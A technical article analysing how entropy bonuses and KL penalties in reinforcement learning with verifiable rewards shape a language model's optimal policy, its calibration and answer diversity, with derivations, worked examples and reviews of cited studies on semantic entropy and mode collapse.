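If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero for any $\kappa$, and the responses keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If one correct proof was a hundred times as likely as another before training, it is still a hundred times as likely at the optimum. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR in general optimises the total probability of correct responses but does not constrain how that probability is split among them.

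The same holds for wrong answers. Suppose the reference gives the right answer 20%, one wrong answer 70% and another wrong answer 10%. With $\kappa = 0.364$, the right answer rises to about 80%, while the wrong ones fall to 17.9% and 2.6%. The ratio between the wrong answers is still seven to one, so one mistake remains much more likely than the other after training.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. Across a range of coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. But a preserved ratio can't explain why some runs ended on 2, since they started from the same model. The optimum seems to explain only part of the collapse, and chance events in training probably explain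 the rest.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. Its proof shows that every response with a probability above zero in the reference policy keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will in practice never be sampled.

A strong KL penalty can preserve real variety if the reference policy has it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares coefficients between 0.001 and 0.3 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. With a coefficient of 0.3 on the PantryPlan task, the trained model scored 0.931 on the paper's diversity measure, against 0.91 for the initial policy, and solved 82.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same coefficient cut that success rate to 20.7%, while a method that rehearses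 past solutions reached 81.6%. The penalty may have limited learning too much. By the formula, if the coefficient applies to whole responses, training with a value of 0.3 can multiply the odds of a right response by at most $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28, which isn't much if the initial policy almost never succeeds.

### Two possible answers

To compare the optimal policy with a belief, we need a case where the belief is known, so we use an invented, idealised one. A model faces a large set of questions that it can't tell apart. Each has two possible answers, A and B, and exactly one is right. A is right on a share $p$ of the questions, and the model's belief in A is also $p$. Each answer has a single wording, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

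The expected reward is $p$ for answering A and $1-p$ for answering B. The optimal policy under an entropy bonus therefore has log-odds of

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{2p-1}{b},$$

while a policy whose answer shares match the belief needs log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two are equal if

$$b = \frac{2p-1}{\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)}.$$

| Belief in A | A's share at $b=0.1$ | A's share at $b=0.364$ | A's share at $b=1$ | $b$ needed for a match |
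|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.9997 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

The entropy coefficient needed to make the policy match the model's belief falls as the belief gets stronger, so no single value works for every question. A coefficient that is too small makes the model overconfident, and one that is too large makes it underconfident.

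Still, $b = 0.364$ does fairly well. It matches a belief of 0.9 almost exactly, and the error is about 0.05 or less for all beliefs between 0.5 and 0.99. Many real models have a much higher ECE. A's share always rises with $p$, so the optimum also keeps the beliefs in the right order. In this example, an entropy bonus therefore changes calibration without harming discrimination. Thinking of a model as choosing between two options gives some reason to expect a well-tuned bonus to help.

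The good value of $b$ depends on the reward scale, though. If the checker gave −1 instead of 0 for wrong answers, the gap between the expected rewards would double. With the same coefficient, a belief of 0.6 would then produce a policy probability of 0.75, and a belief of 0.9 would produce 0.99, even though the beliefs hadn't changed.

### A hundred wordings

The approximation fails if one answer can be written in more ways than the other. In an example with the same $b = 0.364$ and $p = 0.9$, B has 100 equally good wordings while A still has one. The formula applies to each response separately, so A's single wording is nine times as likely as any one wording of B. The odds of A against B are therefore 9 to 100, and A's share drops from 90% to about 8%.

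With $n_A$ wordings of A and $n_B$ of B, the general form is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{2p-1}{b} + \ln\frac{n_A}{n_B}.$$

The number of wordings has nothing to do with which answer is right, but here it counts as if it were evidence. Spreading B over 100 wordings can raise the objective by as much as $0.364 \times \ln 100 = 1.68$, which is more than the reward for a right answer.

If someone measured this model's confidence by sampling it many times, 92% of the samples would agree on B, which has a 10% chance of being right. Sequence entropy would be about 4.5 nats, up from 0.33 when each answer had one wording, while answer entropy would have fallen slightly, from 0.33 to 0.29 nats. A log of sequence entropy would therefore show a large gain in variety even though the model had become badly overconfident in B.

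The problem is worse for real responses because a long solution has far more than 100 possible wordings. Suppose an explanation that leads to B is forty tokens longer than one that leads to A, and each extra token adds 0.25 nats of entropy. B then gains 10 nats of wording entropy, which multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

Having many possible answers causes a similar problem. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a model is certain which number is right, and each number has only one wording, the coefficient that worked for two answers, 0.364, makes the optimal policy give each wrong number $e^{-1/0.364}$, or about 6%, of the right number's probability. With 999 wrong numbers, the policy gives the right answer only 1.5% of the time.

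A KL penalty avoids the problem with wordings. If the reference gives A and B 50% each, then B's 100 wordings share that 50% between them, and their number no longer matters. But the problem returns if a program uses both terms. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a KL penalty together with an entropy bonus:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\kappa/(\kappa+b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\kappa+b}\right).$$

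If the coefficients are equal and add up to 0.364, the exponent on the reference is one half, and 100 wordings multiply B's odds by ten. A's share at $p = 0.9$ would then be 47%.

### Coefficients in real training

Coefficients from real training runs have to be converted before they can be compared with $b$, because the entropy bonus described earlier averages entropy over the tokens of a response, while $b$ multiplies the summed entropy. If every response had exactly $L$ tokens, a per-token coefficient $\beta$ would correspond to $b = \beta/L$. For 1,000 tokens and the coefficient of 0.001 that Jiang and colleagues found safe, $b$ would be one millionth. A belief of 0.6 would then have optimal log-odds of 200,000, which is practically certainty. To get $b = 0.364$ at the same length, an engineer would have to set $\beta$ to 364.

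Even this conversion is rough. Response lengths vary, and a per-response average gives a long response no extra credit for its length. Training programs also usually calculate the bonus at tokens the model has already sampled, so an early token gets no credit for leading to more varied text later.

Training also may not reach the optimum, as in the runs by Jiang and colleagues where entropy exploded. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, entropy can be at most 11.9 nats per token, so at their coefficient of 0.005 the bonus can be at most 0.06. A model that answered more than about 6% of its questions correctly would lose more reward by writing nonsense than it would gain from the bonus. Writing meaningless text was therefore not the best policy under the objective, and training must have drifted there in small steps.

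The formula therefore shows which policy would score best, but it can't predict how a particular run will turn out. At the per-token coefficients people use, the best-scoring policy puts almost all its probability on one answer whether $p$ is 0.6 or 0.99. If a run with an entropy bonus ends with calibrated answers, the calibration came from something other than the objective's optimum.

### Objectives with the right optimum

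For a proper scoring rule, the optimum is $p$ itself. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to A in the two-answer example. The expected reward is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, so raising $q$ changes it at a constant rate of $2p-1$. Whenever $p$ is above one half, the best choice is $q = 1$. An entropy bonus changes the rate to

$$2p - 1 - b\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The entropy bonus pulls $q$ towards one half, with a strength that doesn't depend on $p$. The best $q$ is wherever this pull cancels the push from the reward.

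If the objective is instead to minimize the expected Brier score, increasing $q$ improves the score at a rate of $2(p-q)$, which is positive when $q$ is below $p$, negative when $q$ is above $p$, and zero only when they are equal. The expected logarithmic score, $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, improves at a rate of $\frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}$, which also changes sign exactly at $p$. Both scores are therefore best at $q = p$, with no coefficient to choose, which is why some training methods use one of them to score a model's stated confidence.

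Rewarding spread isn't wrong in itself. Suppose the bonus used $1 - \sum_i q_i^2$, a different measure of spread, where $q_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. With a coefficient of one half, the expected reward plus the bonus is

$$\sum_i p_i q_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 - \sum_i q_i^2\Bigr).$$

This equals one minus half the expected Brier score, summed over all the answers, so it is highest when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. This holds for any number of answers, as long as exactly one is right. It also depends on three conditions that the usual entropy bonus doesn't meet: the bonus must use this measure of spread, it must have this ratio to the reward, and a program must merge all the wordings of an answer before calculating the bonus.

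*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a different problem, the loss of variety in outcomes, but arrives at a related objective. The paper attributes this loss to the expected-reward objective itself, and argues that a KL or entropy term only counteracts the effect and needs careful tuning. It instead divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to a policy that chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the two-answer example, this policy would answer A with probability $p$.

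This happens because the expected update is the same as for the logarithmic score if each update treats the divisor as a fixed number. The paper is about diversity, and the match with calibration depends on what counts as an outcome. If each wording counts as a separate outcome, A again gets a share of 8% in the hundred-wordings example.

### A posterior in form only

The optimal policy under a KL penalty looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(R(y)/\kappa)$ as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, 2022) describes such training as inference towards a target distribution fixed in advance. If the trained policy is a posterior, one might expect it to express what the model should believe after seeing the rewards.

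But it is not a posterior over which answer is right. Return to the two answers, and suppose that the reference is already perfectly calibrated, giving A probability $p$. The optimal log-odds are then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\kappa}.$$

The first term is already the correct value, and the second makes the model overconfident for every finite $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 1$, a belief of 0.6 becomes 0.65 and a belief of 0.9 becomes 0.95. At $\kappa = 0.364$, they become 0.72 and 0.99. This happens because the rewards reflect the same frequencies that the reference already had right, but the formula adds them as if they were new evidence.

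O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) make a more general objection in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. They examine "RL as inference", a family of methods that treat the probability that an action is best as proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. This assumption leads to algorithms with entropy regularisation, such as soft Q-learning. According to them, the resulting "posterior" has no close relationship in general to the agent's epistemic probability that the action is best, which is the probability justified by its observations so far.

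Their example has $N$ actions, only one of which has an unknown reward. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially assigns these two possibilities equal probability. The remaining actions always give slightly less than 1, say 0.999. The agent chooses repeatedly, aiming to maximize its total reward.

The agent believes that action 1 and action 2 each have a 50% chance of being the best action, and that the others have no chance. The entropy-regularised policy does not match these beliefs. Action 2 has an expected reward of zero, since 2 and −2 cancel out, so with ten actions and $b = 0.364$ the policy chooses it only 0.7% of the time. It chooses action 1 about 11% of the time and the eight actions that the agent knows are not the best the other 88%.

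Changing $b$ doesn't help. A smaller value makes action 2 even rarer, and a very large value makes all ten actions equally likely. The formula uses only each action's average reward, which doesn't show whether that reward is uncertain. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, make the same criticism of Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions by this exponential rule. The rule can't distinguish an action the agent has never tried from one it has tried often and found to be poor.

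The two-answer example doesn't show this problem. When exactly one answer is right and the reward is 1 or 0, an answer's expected reward equals its probability of being right, so the policy reflects the right information, but on the wrong scale. In the example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, the policy doesn't reflect that information at all.

### Thompson sampling and K-learning

A policy's randomness can express belief if the policy is designed to do so. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The agent draws one possible version of the world from its posterior and takes the best action in that version. It then updates its beliefs on the result and repeats.

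In the problem with one unknown action, Thompson sampling tries action 2 with probability one half on each round until it has tried it once, which reveals the best action. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that always takes the best action. The best strategy is to try action 2 immediately. Half the time this loses 3, because the agent gets −2 instead of 1, so the expected regret is 1.5. Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 2. Soft Q-learning's regret grows in proportion to the number of actions, even with the best coefficient.

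The entropy of a Thompson sampler's choices measures its uncertainty about which action is best, and it disappears as evidence accumulates. But when a model has only one chance to answer, answering in proportion to its beliefs lowers its accuracy. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 and always answers A is right 90% of the time. If it answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, it is right only 82% of the time, because it sometimes gives the answer it thinks is wrong. At a belief of 0.6, accuracy falls from 60% to 52%. A reward for correctness therefore discourages answering in proportion to belief. A model that states its confidence separately can express its uncertainty and still always give the answer it thinks is most likely.

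O'Donoghue and colleagues also show how to repair the exponential rule. Soft Q-learning averages an action's possible rewards and then takes the exponential. K-learning, a method that O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, takes the exponential of each possible reward first and then averages:

$$\pi(a) \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\mu_a}{b}\right)\right],$$

where $\mu_a$ is the unknown true reward of action $a$ and the average is over the agent's beliefs about it. For actions with a known reward, the order makes no difference. For action 2, the possible reward of 2 now dominates the average instead of cancelling out against −2. With ten actions and $b = 0.364$, the probability of choosing action 2 rises from 0.7% to about 46%.

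K-learning also specifies how to set the coefficient. With that choice, action 2 has a probability of about 0.94, according to the calculation in the paper's appendix, and the regret is at most 2.2. This probability still differs from the agent's belief of 50%, but O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the policy and the belief. The bound means that K-learning will eventually try any action that might be the best. In larger problems, the algorithm approximates the average by adding a bonus to each action's estimated reward. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often.

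Experiments also show the difference. In DeepSea, a grid in which only one long sequence of correct moves leads to a reward, K-learning and Thompson sampling cope well with large grids, but soft Q-learning does not. The pattern was the same with neural networks. O'Donoghue and colleagues object to reading the policy as a belief, but they acknowledge that entropy-regularised methods can perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty. They also leave open how well K-learning would scale to large, complex problems.

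Applied to the two-answer example, the repaired rule gives A odds of

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/b} + (1-p)}{(1-p)\,e^{1/b} + p}.$$

As $b$ gets smaller, this approaches $p/(1-p)$, the odds that the belief implies. At $b = 0.1$ the two agree to three decimal places, whereas the ordinary bonus turns a belief of 0.6 into a probability of 0.88. But the program needs $p$ to calculate these odds, so the rule can only express an uncertainty that the model has already estimated. The rule also still applies to each response separately, so if B has 100 wordings, A's share at $p = 0.9$ is again about 8%.

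## Where does the added entropy go: wording, method or answer?

Added entropy can go into the wording, method or final answer of a response. If we measure a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agree, only entropy in the answer can lower that confidence. In a long response, the answer can hold only a small share of the entropy, so most of any large increase has to go into the wording or method.

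### The chain rule

Write $Y$ for a response to question $x$ and $A$ for its final answer. Anyone who has the response also has the answer, so the entropy of the two together is just the entropy of the response. It is also the entropy of the answer plus whatever entropy the response still has once one knows the answer. Setting the two equal gives

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid x)}_{\text{sequence entropy}} = \underbrace{H(A \mid x)}_{\text{answer entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_a P(a \mid x)\,H(Y \mid A=a,\,x)}_{\text{average wording entropy}}.$$

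Wording entropy here covers everything that varies among responses with the same answer, so it includes differences of method as well as phrasing.

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, one right and one wrong. Early in training, a model gives each answer half the time and always words it the same way. Its sequence entropy is 1 bit (0.69 nats), which comes entirely from the choice of answer. Later, the model gives only the wrong answer, in eight equally likely wordings. The variation in wording now produces 3 bits of sequence entropy, so entropy has tripled while the model has become certain of the wrong answer. If every response is 20 tokens long, the per-token policy entropy in the training log also triples, from 0.035 to 0.104 nats.

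The chain rule also limits how much of an entropy increase can come from the answer. An AIME question has 1,000 possible answers, so answer entropy is at most $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. If sequence entropy is 250 nats, as in the earlier example of 1,000 tokens at 0.25 nats each, at least 97% of it is wording. If an intervention raises policy entropy to 0.30 nats per token, sequence entropy rises by 50 nats. At least 43 of those are wording, even if the model has gone from certainty about the answer to guessing uniformly.

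A large change in the answers can also leave policy entropy almost unchanged. Suppose a model goes from certainty to an even split between two answers while its wording entropy stays the same. This adds 0.69 nats to sequence entropy but only 0.0007 nats to policy entropy, which is too little to notice in a log. But a model that splits between two answers probably also splits between the steps that lead to them, so token entropy could still carry information about errors.

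Answer entropy is easy to measure directly when a program can extract the answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) samples 32 responses per question, averages their token entropies, and separately computes the entropy of the extracted answers. It counts all incomplete responses as one answer, "NA". This rule is sensible but can mislead when training goes wrong. If the exploded model that Jiang and colleagues described never reached an answer in its largely meaningless text, its answer entropy would be zero, the same as for a model that is always right.

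*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* applies the chain rule to single tokens, separating scaffolding (words that organise the text) from content. Suppose "So" and "Therefore" each have a probability of 0.4 and a number has 0.2. Token entropy is 1.05 nats, of which 0.55 comes from the choice between the two connectives and 0.50 from the choice between a connective and the number. The 0.55 may reflect more than wording, because words such as "Then" can steer the reasoning. The choice of connective may settle the method, which may in turn settle the answer.

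### Estimating the answer part

Extracting the answer is harder when it is free text. For this case, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They group sampled answers that mean the same thing and compute the entropy over the groups, weighting each group by the total probability of its answers instead of its share of the samples. In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats, so about 0.6 nats of the original entropy came from wording.

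A smaller language model groups the answers by judging whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand and found these judgements 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts. In mathematics, a program can group responses by their final answer, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* does.

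If a program makes mistakes when grouping sampled answers by meaning, it counts some of the entropy in wording as entropy in the answer, or the reverse. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model said that a broadcaster's digital service started in 1998 in one sample and on 1 October 1998 in two others. The program put the year and the full date in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain although its answers agreed.

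Even with such mistakes, entropy predicts errors better when it is measured over meanings instead of wordings. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for the entropy of the word sequences. When one model gave the same answer, the industrial sector of construction, in several phrasings, sequence entropy flagged it as unreliable and semantic entropy did not. Earlier experiments by Kuhn and colleagues show why the method works. When a 30-billion-parameter model answered TriviaQA questions, ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right.

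Kuhn and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which is the simplest way to raise entropy. Higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate. Semantic entropy predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5, well below the 1 that earlier work had used. Above 0.5, the extra variety made semantic entropy less informative.

These results measure discrimination, not calibration. Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC because a Brier score would need the total probability of every way to express the right answer, which they considered intractable for free text.

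### Errors that repeat

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed, such as when a model names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly in one sample and incorrectly in the next. They state that the method does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

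*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning is the same in 15 random samples and in the greedy response, which the model writes by always choosing the likeliest token. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of only 0.46 for these errors, against 0.88 for inconsistent ones. A value below 0.5 is to be expected, because if every self-consistent error scores zero, no right answer can score lower, and semantic entropy can at best give the two the same score.

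Such errors are common in some settings. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that they stay stable or increase as models get larger, and that reasoning before answering makes errors more consistent. It also cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered each hard science question 50 times. When more than 80% of the samples agreed, the model was still wrong 48% of the time, so agreement overstated its accuracy by at least 28 percentage points.

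*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Wrong answers had an average semantic entropy of 0.115 and right ones 0.060. The difference is in the expected direction, but it gives an AUROC of only 0.58. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92, so the activations contained some information about correctness that was not apparent from the samples.

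The problem also affects training methods that treat low semantic entropy as a sign of an easy question. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* sorts its training questions from low to high semantic entropy on that assumption. A question that the starting model always gets wrong in the same way would be among the first.

### Right answers, wrong answers and methods

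*Not All Entropy Is Equal*, by Yu, Li and Wu, extends the chain rule to include correctness. If $p$ is the share of responses to a question that the checker accepts, then

$$H(Y \mid x) = h(p) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{accepted}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{rejected}),$$

where $h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of the check itself. A fall in sequence entropy can therefore mean that the model has settled whether it gets the question right, that its wrong responses have become rarer or more alike, or that its right responses have become more alike. The formula also doesn't favour success over failure, since $h(p)$ is 0.056 nats for a model that is right 99% of the time and for one that is wrong 99% of the time.

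Yu, Li and Wu then separate accepted responses with valid solutions from those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They group the valid solutions by strategy and distinguish variety between strategies from variety within one strategy. They count strategies by taking the exponential of the strategy entropy, so two equally common strategies count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as 1.38. If training turned the even split into the uneven one, the count would fall to 69% of its original value.

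Assessing calibration also requires a similar division of the wrong responses. Suppose a model fails on 80% of its samples. If all the failures give the same wrong answer, the model is confidently wrong, because agreement among samples gives that answer a confidence of 0.8. If they scatter evenly over 40 wrong answers, each gets 2%, and the right answer is the most common with 20%. The entropy of the correct-or-incorrect check is 0.50 nats in both cases, but answer entropy is 0.50 nats in the first and 3.45 in the second.

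Yu, Li and Wu trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 questions with six RLVR methods: GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO and GTPO. EP-GRPO uses entropy to adjust the advantages, and GTPO limits entropy growth from updates that make confident responses less likely. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, the share of MATH500 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64), and the share of solution strategies retained.

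| Method | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Pass@64, 3B | Pass@64, 7B | Strategies retained, 3B | Strategies retained, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.43% | 31.69% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 24.38% | 33.44% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.75% | 28.56% | 93.2% | not reported | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 23.35% | 35.72% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 92.3% |
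| EP-GRPO | 22.78% | 30.97% | 93.2% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 24.03% | 31.37% | 85.6% | 89.6% | 83.7% | 85.9% |

Accuracy didn't follow entropy across these methods. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and ranked fifth in accuracy. On the larger model, KL-Cov ranked first and Clip-Cov last, even though Clip-Cov's scores come from a checkpoint before the collapse described earlier.

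However, the accuracy differences are noisy. Each of the two AIME sets has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to that benchmark and 0.67 to the average. The gaps between GRPO, DAPO and GTPO on the smaller model are smaller than that. The paper also reports two different MATH500 scores for the 7B Clip-Cov model at step 3,600, 72.8% and 60.8%. These runs therefore give no reason to use entropy as a guide to accuracy.

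All the trained models retained between 83.7% and 99.9% of their strategies, but these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many strategies each model had at the start. A model that went from 1.2 effective strategies to one would retain 83% but lose all its variety of method. Models that retained more of their strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 on the smaller model and 1.00 on the larger one. This would be expected if having several strategies gives a model more chances to solve a problem, but the correlations are based on six and five models respectively, and Yu, Li and Wu call the result exploratory.

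The experiment used one random seed and one model family, and a language model judged which solutions were valid. It didn't estimate variety within strategies, so it can't show how much of the lost entropy was variation in wording. It also didn't measure calibration.

### Wrong responses have higher token entropy

The same experiment gives some of the best evidence that token entropy reflects more than wording. Rejected responses had higher average token entropy than accepted ones. Hard questions alone can't explain this, because the difference persisted when Yu, Li and Wu compared responses to the same questions. They used only questions with at least eight accepted and eight rejected responses, which left 40 to 57 questions per model. The 95% confidence interval excluded equality in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two exceptions were the GTPO models, whose training had driven entropy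 close to zero.

*Lost in Stories* (2026) finds a similar pattern in fiction. The study looked for passages where a long generated story contradicts itself, and measured token entropy in stories by two Qwen3 models. The contradictory passages averaged 1.28 nats for both models, compared with 1.14 and 1.07 for the whole stories. The paper suggests using a local rise in entropy to trigger a check.

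So someone with only the token probabilities can guess which responses are wrong better than chance. But comparing responses to the same question leaves out the errors that matter most for overconfidence. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, that question has no accepted responses, so it can't be among the 40 to 57 questions compared.

The policy entropy in a log is an average over right and wrong responses, weighted by how often each occurs, so it can change with accuracy alone when the two differ in entropy. Suppose wrong responses average 0.30 nats and right ones 0.20. If accuracy rises from 50% to 80% and nothing else changes, policy entropy falls from 0.25 to 0.22 nats. It would rise if accuracy fell instead.

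Adding entropy everywhere doesn't strengthen this signal. If an intervention adds 0.10 nats to every response, the average rises from 0.30 to 0.40 nats for wrong responses and from 0.20 to 0.30 for right ones. The gap is the same, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.33. To improve discrimination, an intervention would have to add more entropy to wrong responses than to right ones, relative to the variation within each group.

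Yu, Li and Wu also looked at which tokens drive entropy down. Using the covariance formula that underlies Clip-Cov, calculated over the whole vocabulary, they correctly predicted the direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints. This is much more accurate than what Hao and colleagues found for the batch estimate at individual tokens, probably because errors at single tokens average out over an interval. In wrong responses, the tokens with the highest 1% of scores accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance, compared with 5% to 18% in right responses. These shares measure how concentrated the pressure is, not its size. For GTPO, tied scores meant that the "top 1%" in wrong responses contained more than half of the tokens.

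### Token entropy and variety of meaning

Token entropy can fall while a model keeps using varied methods. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked both while training MiMO-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. Token entropy collapsed, which the paper attributes to the large majority of low-level tokens becoming predictable. Semantic entropy, used here to measure the variety of reasoning strategies, stayed high. Someone tracking only token entropy would have wrongly concluded that exploration had stopped. The paper's own training method kept semantic entropy higher than GRPO did and reached better validation accuracy.

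Simple diversity scores don't show whether added entropy changes the wording, the method or the answer. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports an average rank correlation of 0.88 between policy entropy and one such score, the variety of five-word sequences, during training. Like entropy, the score counts a paraphrase as something new.

*DyJR* (2026) argues that token entropy cannot distinguish different reasoning procedures from different wording. Its method instead keeps the policy close to responses that recently passed the checker. Across six benchmarks, plain GRPO averaged 29.8%, GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus 29.7%, and DyJR 34.1%. The paper notes that this comparison covers few coefficients or schedules, so a better-tuned bonus might have scored higher.

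The share of token entropy that turns into variety of meaning also differs between models. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts on four tasks: mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. To measure semantic diversity, they converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distances between pairs of vectors.

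They then regressed the log-odds of semantic diversity, a score between 0 and 1, on entropy per token, controlling for task, prompt, model family and length. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy raised the log-odds by 0.69 in base models and by 2.01 in fine-tuned ones, nearly three times as much. At average entropy, however, the log-odds were 0.33 lower in fine-tuned models. Ignoring the length terms, fine-tuned models become more diverse than base models once entropy is more than a quarter of a standard deviation above average. Each extra nat of entropy therefore adds more variety of meaning in fine-tuned models, but they usually have far less entropy.

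The same rise in policy entropy in training logs can therefore correspond to very different changes in meaning, depending on the model. Extra variety in meaning doesn't imply extra variety in the answers, because two solutions to a mathematics problem that end in 41 and 42 may have almost the same vector, while two correct proofs by different methods may have vectors that are far apart. The fine-tuning was instruction tuning, not RLVR, and Cheng and colleagues describe their analysis as descriptive rather than causal. They add that entropy measures don't directly capture whether an output is factual.

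Entropy per token and sequence entropy can move in opposite directions. In the paper's story-writing data, fine-tuning cut Gemma's entropy per token from about 2.1 to 0.8 nats but raised its sequence entropy from 692 to 892 nats. Going by the paper's figures, the average story grew from about 330 to 1,100 tokens. Anyone logging only the average per token would have concluded that entropy had collapsed.

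### A wider choice of first token

Variety at one position does not always lead to variety in complete outputs. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned twelve models to draw random numbers from specified distributions. They use "calibration" to mean matching a requested distribution, which they distinguish from calibrated uncertainty about facts. They then gave the models 102 open-ended requests, such as naming a random city, and sampled 100 answers to each.

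Baldelli and colleagues measured variety at the first position by counting how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability. With the version of their training that specifies the whole target distribution, this number rose for all twelve models, and the share of distinct answers rose significantly for eight of them. For Qwen3-14B, the number of tokens rose from 3.5 to 536, and the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49%.

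For three models, the share of distinct answers fell. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 45 first tokens to 711, while its share of distinct answers fell from 57% to 45%. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 29 first tokens to 86, while its share fell from 36% to 19%. This may be because the count of first tokens doesn't measure how evenly the probability is spread. A model can need hundreds of tokens to reach 90% and still put half its probability on a single one. Different openings can also lead to the same answer.

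A larger share of distinct answers didn't always make the responses more useful either. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that share rose from 36% to 73%, but its score on NoveltyBench, a test that rewards responses for being both different and good, fell from 3.79 to 2.18.

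## Does lowering confidence on every question improve calibration?

Lowering confidence on every question improves average calibration if the model starts out overconfident and worsens it if the model is already calibrated. It adds no information about which answers are doubtful in either case, even when the intervention works as intended and the added entropy affects the final answers instead of their wording.

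### One temperature, two starting points

The simplest way to flatten a distribution is to divide every logit by a temperature $T$ above 1. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives its favourite a probability $q$, the new probability $q'$ satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 2$, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The most likely answer stays the same, so a program that always picks it is right just as often. Sampling long responses at a high temperature is riskier because it can also produce invalid output.

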